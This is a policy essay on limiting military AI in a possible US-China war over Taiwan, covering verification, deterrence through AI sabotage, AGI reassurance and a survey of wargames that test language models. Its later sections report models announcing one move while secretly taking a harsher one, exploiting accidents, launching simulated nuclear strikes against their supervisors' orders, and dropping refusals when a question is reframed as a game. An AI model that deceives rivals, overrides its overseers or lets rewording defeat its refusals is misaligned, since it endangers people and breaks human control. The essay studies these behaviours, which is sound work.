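### A limit costs more to the side that relies on AI

In a war over Taiwan, China could fight from bases along its own coast, while most American ships and aircraft would have to cross the Pacific. In the first days China would probably have far more forces nearby. AI might offset this advantage by letting a few people direct many drones and by finding targets faster. A rule that slowed both sides equally could therefore hurt the United States more. The commission also expected China and Russia to ignore a ban. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* presents this as an objection that a treaty would hurt only the countries that obeyed it.

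A formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War helps to test this argument. If every unit can fire at any enemy unit, a force's strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers. Suppose 100 American drones face 200 Chinese ones. If AI makes each American drone four times as effective and does not improve China's, each side has a strength of 40,000. A limit that takes AI away from both reduces the American strength to 10,000 and leaves China's at 40,000. But if AI makes both sides' drones four times as effective, China's force is four times as strong as the American one with or without the limit.

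So being outnumbered is not in itself a reason to refuse a limit. A limit that both sides keep hurts the United States only if AI helps it more than it helps China, and nobody knows whether it would. American companies have the best general models, but China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, and a war between swarms of cheap drones might favour the country with more factories. A limit that only the United States kept would be much worse for it, and in the second example would put it behind by 16 to one.

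How much a military gives up by accepting a limit also depends on what the limit covers. A rule against software ordering a nuclear launch would not weaken an outnumbered fleet. A rule on drones could exempt attacks on warships at sea, where the American need is greatest. NSCAI itself thought that a weapon in a predictable, thinly populated environment, such as underwater, would need human authorisation less often than one in a city. Heavy merchant traffic in the Taiwan Strait would complicate such an exemption, but the United States would still give up much less than under a rule covering every attack everywhere.

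### Nobody can inspect the software

NSCAI concluded that states had no practical way to show each other whether a weapon was autonomous. Inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, which governments would refuse.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why nuclear inspections were easier to accept in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's other forces, because nuclear facilities stand apart from the rest of the economy. AI runs through both civilian industry and the armed forces, so an inspector who sees enough to check a promise may also see enough to copy a design or find a flaw. Dodge and Hochberg add that one model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design proteins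 on the same day, with no change for an inspector to notice. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

War would make inspection harder still. Governments would send inspectors home, and programmers might change a drone's software every few days to cope with new jamming, so even an honest inspection would soon be out of date.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suggests a partial solution in the Perry World House collection, in which governments would track computing power. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and each chip can do only so many calculations a second. If a country can account for what most of its chips were doing, little capacity is left for secret projects. Special hardware might also confirm that a model has not changed since an inspection. Brundage thinks this could work for the largest AI systems but not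 for the many smaller ones. It might therefore support a promise about the most advanced general models, but it wouldn't help with a drone's approval step, which takes almost no computing power.

Vaynman and Volpe put more hope in how governments choose to deploy their systems. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union based long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos in remote areas while the space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart. Armed forces could likewise run their AI on separate networks and distinctive chips. That would help an inspector recognise military AI, but not learn which rules it was following.

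A more promising reply is that some limits may hold without inspection. NSCAI called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", yet it still wanted the United States, Russia and China to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by breaking a deal whatever the other does. But it also argued that states would have less reason to automate their launch systems if they trusted their rivals not to, which fits a different game, the stag hunt. There, each side prefers to keep the deal as long as it expects the other to keep it. These illustrative payoffs to one state have that pattern:

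| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the limit | 4 | 0 |
| State breaks it | 3 | 2 |

If the state thinks its rival will keep the limit with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from keeping the limit itself and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from breaking it. Keeping it is at least as good when *p* is two-thirds or more. If breaking the limit alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the state would do better by breaking the limit however much it trusted its rival.

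The nuclear launch rule probably resembles a stag hunt. Software that might launch by mistake also endangers the country that owns it, and some governments might keep a human in charge whatever their rivals did. Requiring human approval for drone attacks looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that secretly drops the requirement may win battles. The commission's objection is therefore close to decisive for drones.

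### Jamming disarms a weapon that needs approval

If the rules require a person to approve an attack, the enemy can stop a drone by jamming its radio link, which leaves it to circle, turn back or crash. Both armies in Ukraine have moved towards more autonomous drones partly for this reason. NSCAI warned that requiring a person to authorise every step of an attack could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which are less precise and might do more damage around the target.

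The commission also gave most of the answer. It argued that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the remaining steps alone while that person stays accountable. It also suggested points at which some weapons would have to stop and obtain new authorisation. For example, an officer might authorise a drone to attack a certain class of warship, in a set area, for the next 40 minutes. Jamming could not cancel that approval because the drone would already have it. After 40 minutes, the drone would turn back or ditch in the sea.

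However, approval given in advance becomes outdated as ships move. A warship travelling at 30 knots can cover about 37 km in 40 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 4,300 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the circle is only about 270 square kilometres. Because the area grows with the square of the time, a short time limit gives the officer a much better idea of what the drone will meet.

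The problem is harder on land, where a missile truck may look like any other truck and civilians may be close by. Just Security objected to the commission's report on the ground that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target. Limits on time and area reduce the uncertainty about the target but do not remove it. Still, the jamming argument mainly defeats rules that require approval at the last moment, and a force could give up that requirement and keep a real limit.

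### Talks take years and a crisis lasts days

Brundage points out that arms control agreements with serious verification have taken years to research, negotiate and carry out. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014 and still had not agreed on a definition when NSCAI reported in 2021. They would be unlikely to agree on one while Taiwan was under missile attack.

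But leaders imposed many of the limits in earlier crises simply by giving orders, as Washington did over Manchuria and Moscow did over Cuba. A president could forbid cyberattacks on China's nuclear networks just as quickly.

An order works only if the forces can obey it. If a drone's software has no setting that restricts it to ships, engineers will not be able to write and test one in a few hours. If American planners have not identified which Chinese satellites carry nuclear orders, cyber units will not know what to avoid. Leaders therefore need to prepare these options before a crisis, even if they negotiate nothing.

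Limits that enemies improvise will probably cover places and targets that both can see, such as a ban on drone attacks on the Chinese mainland, rather than how software works. Such limits may be good enough, because a rule that keeps all weapons away from the mainland also keeps autonomous ones away, without either side having to inspect the other's code.

### Announced restraint may invite an attack

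If Beijing knows what American forces will not do, it can plan around those limits and, as Schelling feared, may be more willing to start a war. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, describes a similar problem with threats. An opponent can learn from a precise red line how close it can safely come, when a vaguer threat might have kept it further away.

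Mueller also argues that deterrence depends on reassurance as well as threats, because a government deciding whether to attack compares war with what it expects to happen otherwise. Japan's leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought their prospects without one were desperate. If Chinese leaders believed an AI-run cyberattack was about to disable their nuclear forces, waiting would look dangerous to them too. A promise to leave those forces alone would make waiting look safer if they believed it.

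Whether an announcement weakens deterrence therefore depends on what it gives up or reveals. A pledge to spare China's nuclear networks leaves the United States free to sink an invasion fleet, and its threat to do so is the one that matters most to Taiwan. If the United States announced that its drones cannot attack without a radio link, the PLA would know exactly what to jam. The Pentagon could keep such a limit secret, but then China would have nothing to reciprocate.

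### A freeze helps whoever is behind

Dodge and Hochberg think China is interested in AI arms control for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat. American law would hold American companies to a treaty, they argue, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. Second, China is behind in the most advanced models and the chips that run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and deny China chips, software and expertise.

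Their evidence that China would cheat comes mainly from trade agreements, and their examples of broken arms treaties are German and Soviet. They could have cited the centre line in the Taiwan Strait, which is a better guide to military restraint than a trade dispute. China abandoned the line once it had the aircraft to do so, and faced few consequences.

The argument about being behind is a reason to oppose a freeze on development, but a much weaker reason to oppose limits on use. A rule that humans must order any nuclear launch does not slow American laboratories. A freeze does not always favour the weaker side either. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan fewer capital ships than the United States, and Japan eventually withdrew. If the American lead in AI is likely to shrink, Washington may get better terms now than later, though the same prospect gives Beijing a reason to wait.

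During a war, battlefield results would also make proposed limits suspect. A government that proposed limiting drones after losing a drone battle would seem to want time to recover, and its enemy would probably refuse.

### What a state gains by holding back

A government may also want limits for its own purposes, whether or not it trusts its enemy.

The most important purpose of limits is to keep a war between nuclear powers from turning nuclear. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make cities invulnerable to nuclear attack. A state could respond to better missile defences in many ways, including smuggling bombs into the enemy's cities beforehand. The United States might therefore use AI to win every battle around Taiwan and still face the destruction of its own cities. An extra military advantage is worth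 little if using it makes Chinese leaders think they are about to lose their nuclear forces.

Leaders also want control of their own forces. Although NSCAI opposed a ban, it shared the fear that AI weapons could escalate a conflict by accident. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*, Work said that American systems may choose how to carry out a task that a person has set, but that the military was "staying far away" from systems that choose their own goals. A president who offers a ceasefire needs forces that stop when told, and a swarm out of radio contact may not receive the order.

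NSCAI also feared that a treaty could divide allies, and that if they joined without the United States, their forces would find it harder to fight alongside American ones. But concern for allies is also a reason to accept some limits. The United States would rely heavily on bases in Japan, and under a 1960 agreement it must consult Tokyo before launching most combat operations from them. Tokyo might object to an AI-run attack on China's nuclear networks if it expected China to retaliate with missiles.

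Finally, a military has reason to save some capabilities for later. A hidden flaw in an enemy network is useful only until the enemy finds and repairs it, and an attack tends to reveal the flaw. Holding back keeps the option for a more important moment and preserves the threat of using it, much as unused gas stocks did in the Second World War. But if commanders learn that the enemy is about to repair the flaw, they have a reason to attack immediately.

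### Promises about advanced general AI

So far, AI has given militaries an advantage in particular fights. Some researchers expect far more from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as people, and from superintelligence, which would do it far better. They worry that the first country to build such systems could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to impose its will on all others indefinitely. A rival that feared this might attack before it happened.

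In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them. They doubt the advantage is possible, but a rival that feared it might go to war anyway.

They identify two basic obstacles. One is the *power shift* problem, in which a promise made today has to bind a country that has since become much more powerful. If breaking a promise brings a loss of *c* and a gain of *G*, a purely self-interested government keeps it only while *c* is at least as large as *G*. Trade sanctions that cost a trillion dollars would hurt the United States now, but might hardly matter if AI had made its economy many times larger. The other is the *type shift* problem, in which a government's intentions change. Beijing may trust one president and not the next, or may suspect that the same president would become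 more aggressive once nobody could resist.

The usual ways of making a promise believable work poorly for both. A government can *tie its hands*, for example by making the promise in public, so that it would suffer more for breaking its word. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments could punish the United States only while it still needed them. Spending money to demonstrate good intentions works even worse. An aggressive government would gladly spend it too, since it has more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is ready.

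Patell and Guest therefore consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make the feared action impossible or nearly impossible. The United States might build only AI that lacked certain dangerous abilities, or that reliably refused to help destroy another country. China would then have to confirm that every known American system met this standard and that there were no secret ones. It would also have to keep checking, because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. An apparently harmless research model might still invent a new weapon or help build a successor that lacked the guarantee.

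They also discuss placing American AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The Americans could use the chips remotely in the meantime. But a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back.

They also argue, more hopefully, that complete reassurance may be unnecessary. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would use that advantage to destroy China. The combined chance of disaster is 12.5 percent. If American measures halved the last probability, the combined chance would fall to about 6 percent, which might be low enough for Chinese leaders to prefer waiting to war.

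### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt, who chaired the AI commission, and Wang (2025) would rely on threats rather than promises. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling the training of its models and, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. To keep these attacks from leading to war, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and using AI to help with inspections. They think this could work without long treaty negotiations.

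Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is believable. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. He also objects to the comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence became stable because each side could retaliate after being attacked, whereas MAIM rewards the side that attacks first.

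The threat of sabotage also depends on good intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how a government might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and carry out needless sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states would be tempted to sabotage threatening AI projects anyway, and that the right safeguards could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. They are probably right about the temptation, but that does not make deterrence stable.

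*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the United States and China. In a simple one-off game, cooperation produced the most economic growth, but sabotage was each side's best choice. The outlook worsened when Root added the chance of a pre-emptive strike or let the game repeat, even though repetition often helps cooperation. It improved only when Root added dangers that both countries shared, such as terrorists misusing AI or people losing control of it.

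### Preparing to survive

Two proposals from RAND would instead make an attack less worthwhile. Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, each country would pledge not to attack the other's AI programme, collect better intelligence on its progress, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its own society and AI industry by dispersing, hiding and hardening important sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a tougher AI industry, as well as ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI forces, but would not try to slow AI down.

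Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, so that neither government ever faces a single moment when it must attack or submit. That is far from certain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note how much AI already contributes to its own development and take seriously the possibility that its capabilities will rise very rapidly. They also warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, though they do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

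### What would be left after the first missiles

A war over Taiwan would test all these ideas at once, even if it had nothing to do with superintelligence. Mueller notes that either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken the other country or force it to give in. Mazarr's pledge covers attacks meant to stop AI progress, so a government could bomb a data centre that ran the enemy's targeting software and still claim to be keeping the pledge. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and a blockade would cut off that supply regardless of any promises.

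MAIM would probably fare worse. A failed training run leads to an investigation in peacetime, but in a crisis, a country that lost power at a data centre also serving its armed forces might think a general attack had begun and respond accordingly. Once the two countries were at war, the threat of sabotage would also lose most of its deterrent effect, since each would already have reason to carry it out.

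Public promises depend on voters, legislators and foreign governments being willing to punish a leader who breaks them, and few would do so while their own side was under attack. Chips held abroad might keep some value as a guarantee if the host country stayed neutral, but a country at war would badly want them back.

The protective measures in the RAND plans have the best chance of lasting, because they do not depend on the enemy keeping its word. They are expensive, they don't oblige anyone to hold back, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender left exposed. But a president who knows that American data centres and networks can survive the first night of a conflict has less reason to use every capability that depends on them immediately.

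## Wargames and experiments on AI in crises, 2016–2026

No two nuclear powers have fought each other with AI on both sides, so researchers study such conflicts through wargames, in which people play leaders or commanders responding to a made-up crisis. Researchers now also give these roles to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some human players gave their weapons more autonomy to show resolve. Language models often escalated, though how often depended heavily on the game's set-up. None of these studies tested whether two sides would keep to a previously agreed limit on military AI.

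### Whether people delegate under pressure

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame with AI and autonomous forces for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, which makes some sense because an enemy cannot hope to frighten a machine into backing down. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation.

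This is the most direct experimental support for the machine-speed argument, but it comes from a single game, and RAND called the work exploratory. Designers of such games also have to decide how quickly the machines react and to what. The result therefore shows that players can fail to foresee what fast systems will do together, but not how often real systems would behave that way. Signalling is also harder outside a game, because a commander would have to announce the setting and might not be believed.

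There is some evidence that such an announcement could work. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) describes a survey experiment in which Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. If leaders believe this, they have a reason to delegate other than saving time.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a larger game with 214 people from universities, government, the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The players formed 48 teams, each advising an American president in a scenario set in 2026. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team recommended rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, which could stay off, help with targeting or run fully automatically.

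The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well the crew knew how to use it. Neither difference had a statistically detectable effect on what the teams recommended. This is some evidence against the view that commanders will hold back weapons they distrust, although a comparison between two groups of about 24 teams could easily miss a moderate effect.

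In the second half of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Teams now responded differently depending on whether China seemed to want escalation or calm. Of the teams that had taken aggressive steps earlier, 94 percent did so again. About 65 percent (plus or minus roughly 14 points) of the teams that had earlier taken steps to calm the crisis also took aggressive steps this time. This suggests that early caution is a poor guide to what the same people will do after the first casualties, but the researchers counted all aggressive actions alike, so the figures do not measure how violent the responses were.

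Using weapons with no people on board can also calm a crisis. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play similar crises with crewed aircraft or with drones. They retaliated less forcefully over a lost drone than over a lost crew. The drones had remote pilots, so the effect came from the absence of people on board, not from autonomy. However, players' behaviour in RAND's game suggested that crewed systems may deter better. An enemy has less reason to avoid shooting down a drone if its owner is less likely to retaliate.

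Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) found that Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, or that the weapons would protect American troops. Both conditions would probably hold in a war over Taiwan. But people who approve of developing a weapon may not approve of breaking a promise, and no president would have time to consult the public during a missile attack.

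### How far people escalate on their own

Language models should be compared with real human players, who are not always cautious. CSIS's *Confronting Armageddon*, which The Republic of Agora (2024) reposted, describes wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan played by people. The Chinese team faced the defeat of its invasion force in 12 games, and in seven of those it recommended using nuclear weapons. Three of the seven ended in a global nuclear catastrophe after the American team attacked Chinese cities. In another two of the seven, the American team withdrew and left China holding part of Taiwan.

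CSIS warned against inferring the real probability of nuclear use from these games, which did not fully represent political leaders. Even if the 12 games were a fair sample of real crises, they would be consistent with a true rate of nuclear use anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent. The games show that informed people can persuade themselves to use nuclear weapons without help from software.

Other games have people compete over AI itself. In Intelligence Rising, typically four teams represent technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

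RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers after an AI crisis has begun. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND has now completed hundreds of runs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the normal process. That preference fits the concern about pre-emption in the debate over superintelligence. However, participants recommend a response only for the American government, so no one has to decide on China's behalf whether to trust the United States.

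### Early tests of language models

Researchers have long worried about machine players. Lamparth and colleagues recount that when the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, the games became more "rational" but involved more nuclear use.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries, with options ranging from peaceful diplomacy to invasion and nuclear attack. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions remained more common than violent ones, but most models produced rare outbursts of extreme violence. Rivera's team found no reliable pattern for predicting these outbursts.

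A simple average hides this kind of risk. Leaders in a crisis may consult an AI adviser hundreds of times. If it proposes a nuclear attack an average of once in 100 answers, they will probably receive at least one such proposal, even if its other answers are sensible.

Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the same Taiwan Strait game as their human experts. GPT-3.5, the oldest, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models did not behave more like people. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire until fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting.

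GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to its instructions, even though these included avoiding escalation. This may be because the first priority was to protect American lives. Telling the models that all the players were strict pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no detectable difference. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with each other, so a leader who used such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would hear few opposing views.

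The National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a test closer to actual use. In its *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI version of the US National Security Council responded to the same crisis as human players. The AI occasionally proposed moves that the players hadn't thought of but would have adopted, and it left some questions completely unanswered. That mixture could be hard to manage, because the good ideas give people a reason to keep consulting an AI that sometimes doesn't answer.

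In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which factors drive a model's advice. He gave GPT-4o mini 640 short descriptions of a possible war, 100 times each, and asked it to score an invasion from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). Strong domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and good odds of victory by about 23. Harms such as casualties and economic damage each lowered it by much less, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect. In the two scenarios that closely resembled Taiwan, the average score was 30 for the power invading the island and 43 for the power defending it.

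### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's games are the most detailed between language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public statement of what it would do and a secret action, which could differ from the statement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

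Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. That figure may be too high, because it seems to count every move ranked at or above tactical use, including threats of strategic attack, which rank above an actual strike on the battlefield. Still, the models plainly treated small nuclear strikes as an ordinary military option. None ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to back down only a quarter of the time.

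GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. Without one, it escalated so little that it lost all four of its games against other models, and it crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its games. With one, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six of eight. The games with deadlines resemble a crisis in which leaders expect to lose unless they act soon. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

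Payne also built in accidents. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was informed. Britain faced a similar problem after the sinking of the *Athenia*, when it had to guess whether Germany had intended the attack. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. Some models planned to exploit the confusion rather than clear it up, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less violent action that an accident escalated.

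### How much the set-up matters

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, began with a similar crisis and got a very different result. Their two AI players, Red and Blue, had nuclear weapons and a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and could describe any move. In the first version, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still avoided war. In the third, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players fought a nuclear war.

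League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they could not tell whether the goal, the free choice of moves or something else explained the difference from Payne's games. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead point to the written record that models learn from, which is full of deterrence theory and threats but contains much less about how crises calm down. Both the goal and the training material could matter, since a model may have learned a lot of aggressive strategy and apply it mainly when told to win.

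If the goal matters that much, it also matters which official writes it. A staff officer who asks how best to defeat a blockade may get very different advice from one who asks how to end it.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last turn of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy the opponent and win the game without retaliation. Some models recommended launching far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal is therefore weak protection if rewording the question removes it. The game is a poor guide to a crisis with China because China could retaliate.

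### The CSIS benchmarks

A benchmark asks many models the same fixed questions, which allows far more trials than a wargame. CSIS and the company Scale AI built one on foreign policy crises, and it produced 66,473 data points. According to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published before the two leaders met in May 2026, the Chinese model Qwen2 picked the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time. Two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as escalatory. The 45 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what human experts would have chosen, and escalation is sometimes the right answer.

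The same article previewed a follow-up on nuclear decisions. It reported that DeepSeek, another Chinese model, recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than other models to advise countries to acquire them.

The full study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), came out in August and does not support either claim. The researchers asked eight models about 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Nearly all answers advised against acquiring nuclear weapons, with no significant difference between any two models. The August figures deserve more trust than the earlier article's because the researchers published the method and the answers with them. Policymakers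 who read only the earlier article would have gone into the summit with the wrong impression.

Nuclear threats were much more common than nuclear use. Threats and use together made up 8 percent of answers from ERNIE and 23 percent from GLM, both Chinese models. So a model's country of origin did not predict its advice, and the country it was advising mattered more. Across all models, the rate was 31 percent when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, with China in between. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in nuclear strategy.

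The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model's answer was a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. For DeepSeek, that figure was 42 percent. An official who disliked the first answer could repeat the question until they got one they preferred.

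Both this study and Payne's games tested GPT-5.2. In this study, telling the model that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised its rate of nuclear answers by only 4.2 percentage points. Its behavior changed far more under the deadlines in Payne's games. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a model that looks steady when it answers single questions may not stay steady over a long contest it is losing.

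All the models that these studies name have since been overtaken, some of them long ago.

| Study | Models | Age by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 | Long outdated |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Long outdated |
| Chupilkin | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Outdated |
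| First CSIS benchmark | Several, including Qwen2, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek | Outdated |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Recent, since replaced |
| Jensen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 | Recent, since replaced |

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, and better reasoning alone may not make those models safer. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, some built to reason at length before answering. Fujimoto and Benz report that the extra reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour.

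### Whether players keep limits they agreed

None of the studies in this section directly tested whether two teams would keep an agreed limit on military AI when each had a private reason to break it, though several came close.

The public statements models made in Payne's experiment are the nearest thing to an agreement on limits. Overall, the models did what they had announced about 70 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 matched its statements in 84 percent of its low-level moves, but 70 percent of its mid-level moves and 60 percent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents had records of this and still failed to adjust. A leader who judged a rival by its conduct in small matters would have made the same mistake. These statements differ from an agreement, however, because each covered only one turn and the other side promised nothing in return. The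 model also chose its statement and its action together, so when they differed, it was bluffing from the start rather than abandoning a limit under pressure.

The teams in Lamparth's game wrote rules for an AI weapon but never had to decide whether to keep them, because the president used the weapon regardless of their advice. China had also made no matching promise.

Xu and colleagues tested whether AI models would obey a limit imposed by their own side. In simulations, some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A government that relies on instructions to an AI system to enforce a promised limit could therefore break its promise unintentionally. A physical barrier, such as a launch system with no connection to the model, would be safer than an instruction.

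Jensen and colleagues asked models whether a country should cooperate with arms control. GLM and Gemini advised against it about 70 percent of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 favoured it slightly more often than not. When the researchers reran a few of these questions with "none of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Models also cited limits that a country had already announced. A quarter of the reviewed answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An AI adviser might therefore remind leaders of an old promise, although they could easily ignore the reminder.

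Some games leave players little room for restraint. CSIS's *Red Kraken* simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A side won a round by placing at least three more tokens on a target than its opponent. In the first round, the Chinese team concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. The game can show where an attacker might strike, but a team that held back would have lost the round.

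In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that players needed international cooperation to manage the danger, but negotiations during the crisis moved too slowly to provide it. They recommended arrangements that governments could activate quickly, which would require agreeing on them in advance.

A wargame that properly tests the earlier model of restraint would not be hard to design. Two teams could agree that a person must approve every drone attack, and each could secretly remove the approval step. The organisers could vary how long a team takes to discover its opponent's breach, from one turn to ten. If the model is right, teams should cheat much more when discovery is slow. We would learn more from even a few dozen of these games than from another study of how often chatbots choose nuclear war.

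### Why players may be bolder or more careful than leaders

League and Dawson think wargames give players a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not share. Players have given up their time and want something to happen. Nobody dies in a game, and players don't have to explain their decisions to a parliament or a grieving family. Games also skip the months in which most crises fade away.

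Fixed menus of responses can also distort the results by leaving out what a careful leader would do, such as asking for more information or calling an ally. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the menu, the models did so in 19 percent of the escalation answers. Most of their alternatives resembled something already on the list, so the menu does not seem to have distorted the results very much, at least for language models.

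Fear is probably the largest omission from these experiments. Payne suggests that a model can discuss nuclear war without the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. But he also raises the possibility that the nuclear taboo looks strong only because no crisis has yet pushed leaders hard enough to break it.

But fear does not always make people careful, as the captain of the submarine B-59 showed. Experts in a seminar room are rested, can hear each other and know that nobody is shooting at them. They also know that researchers are recording what they say, which may make them act more responsibly than they would at sea. A game that makes players too bold at the start of a crisis may also make them too calm once the fighting begins, when limits on AI weapons would come under the most strain.

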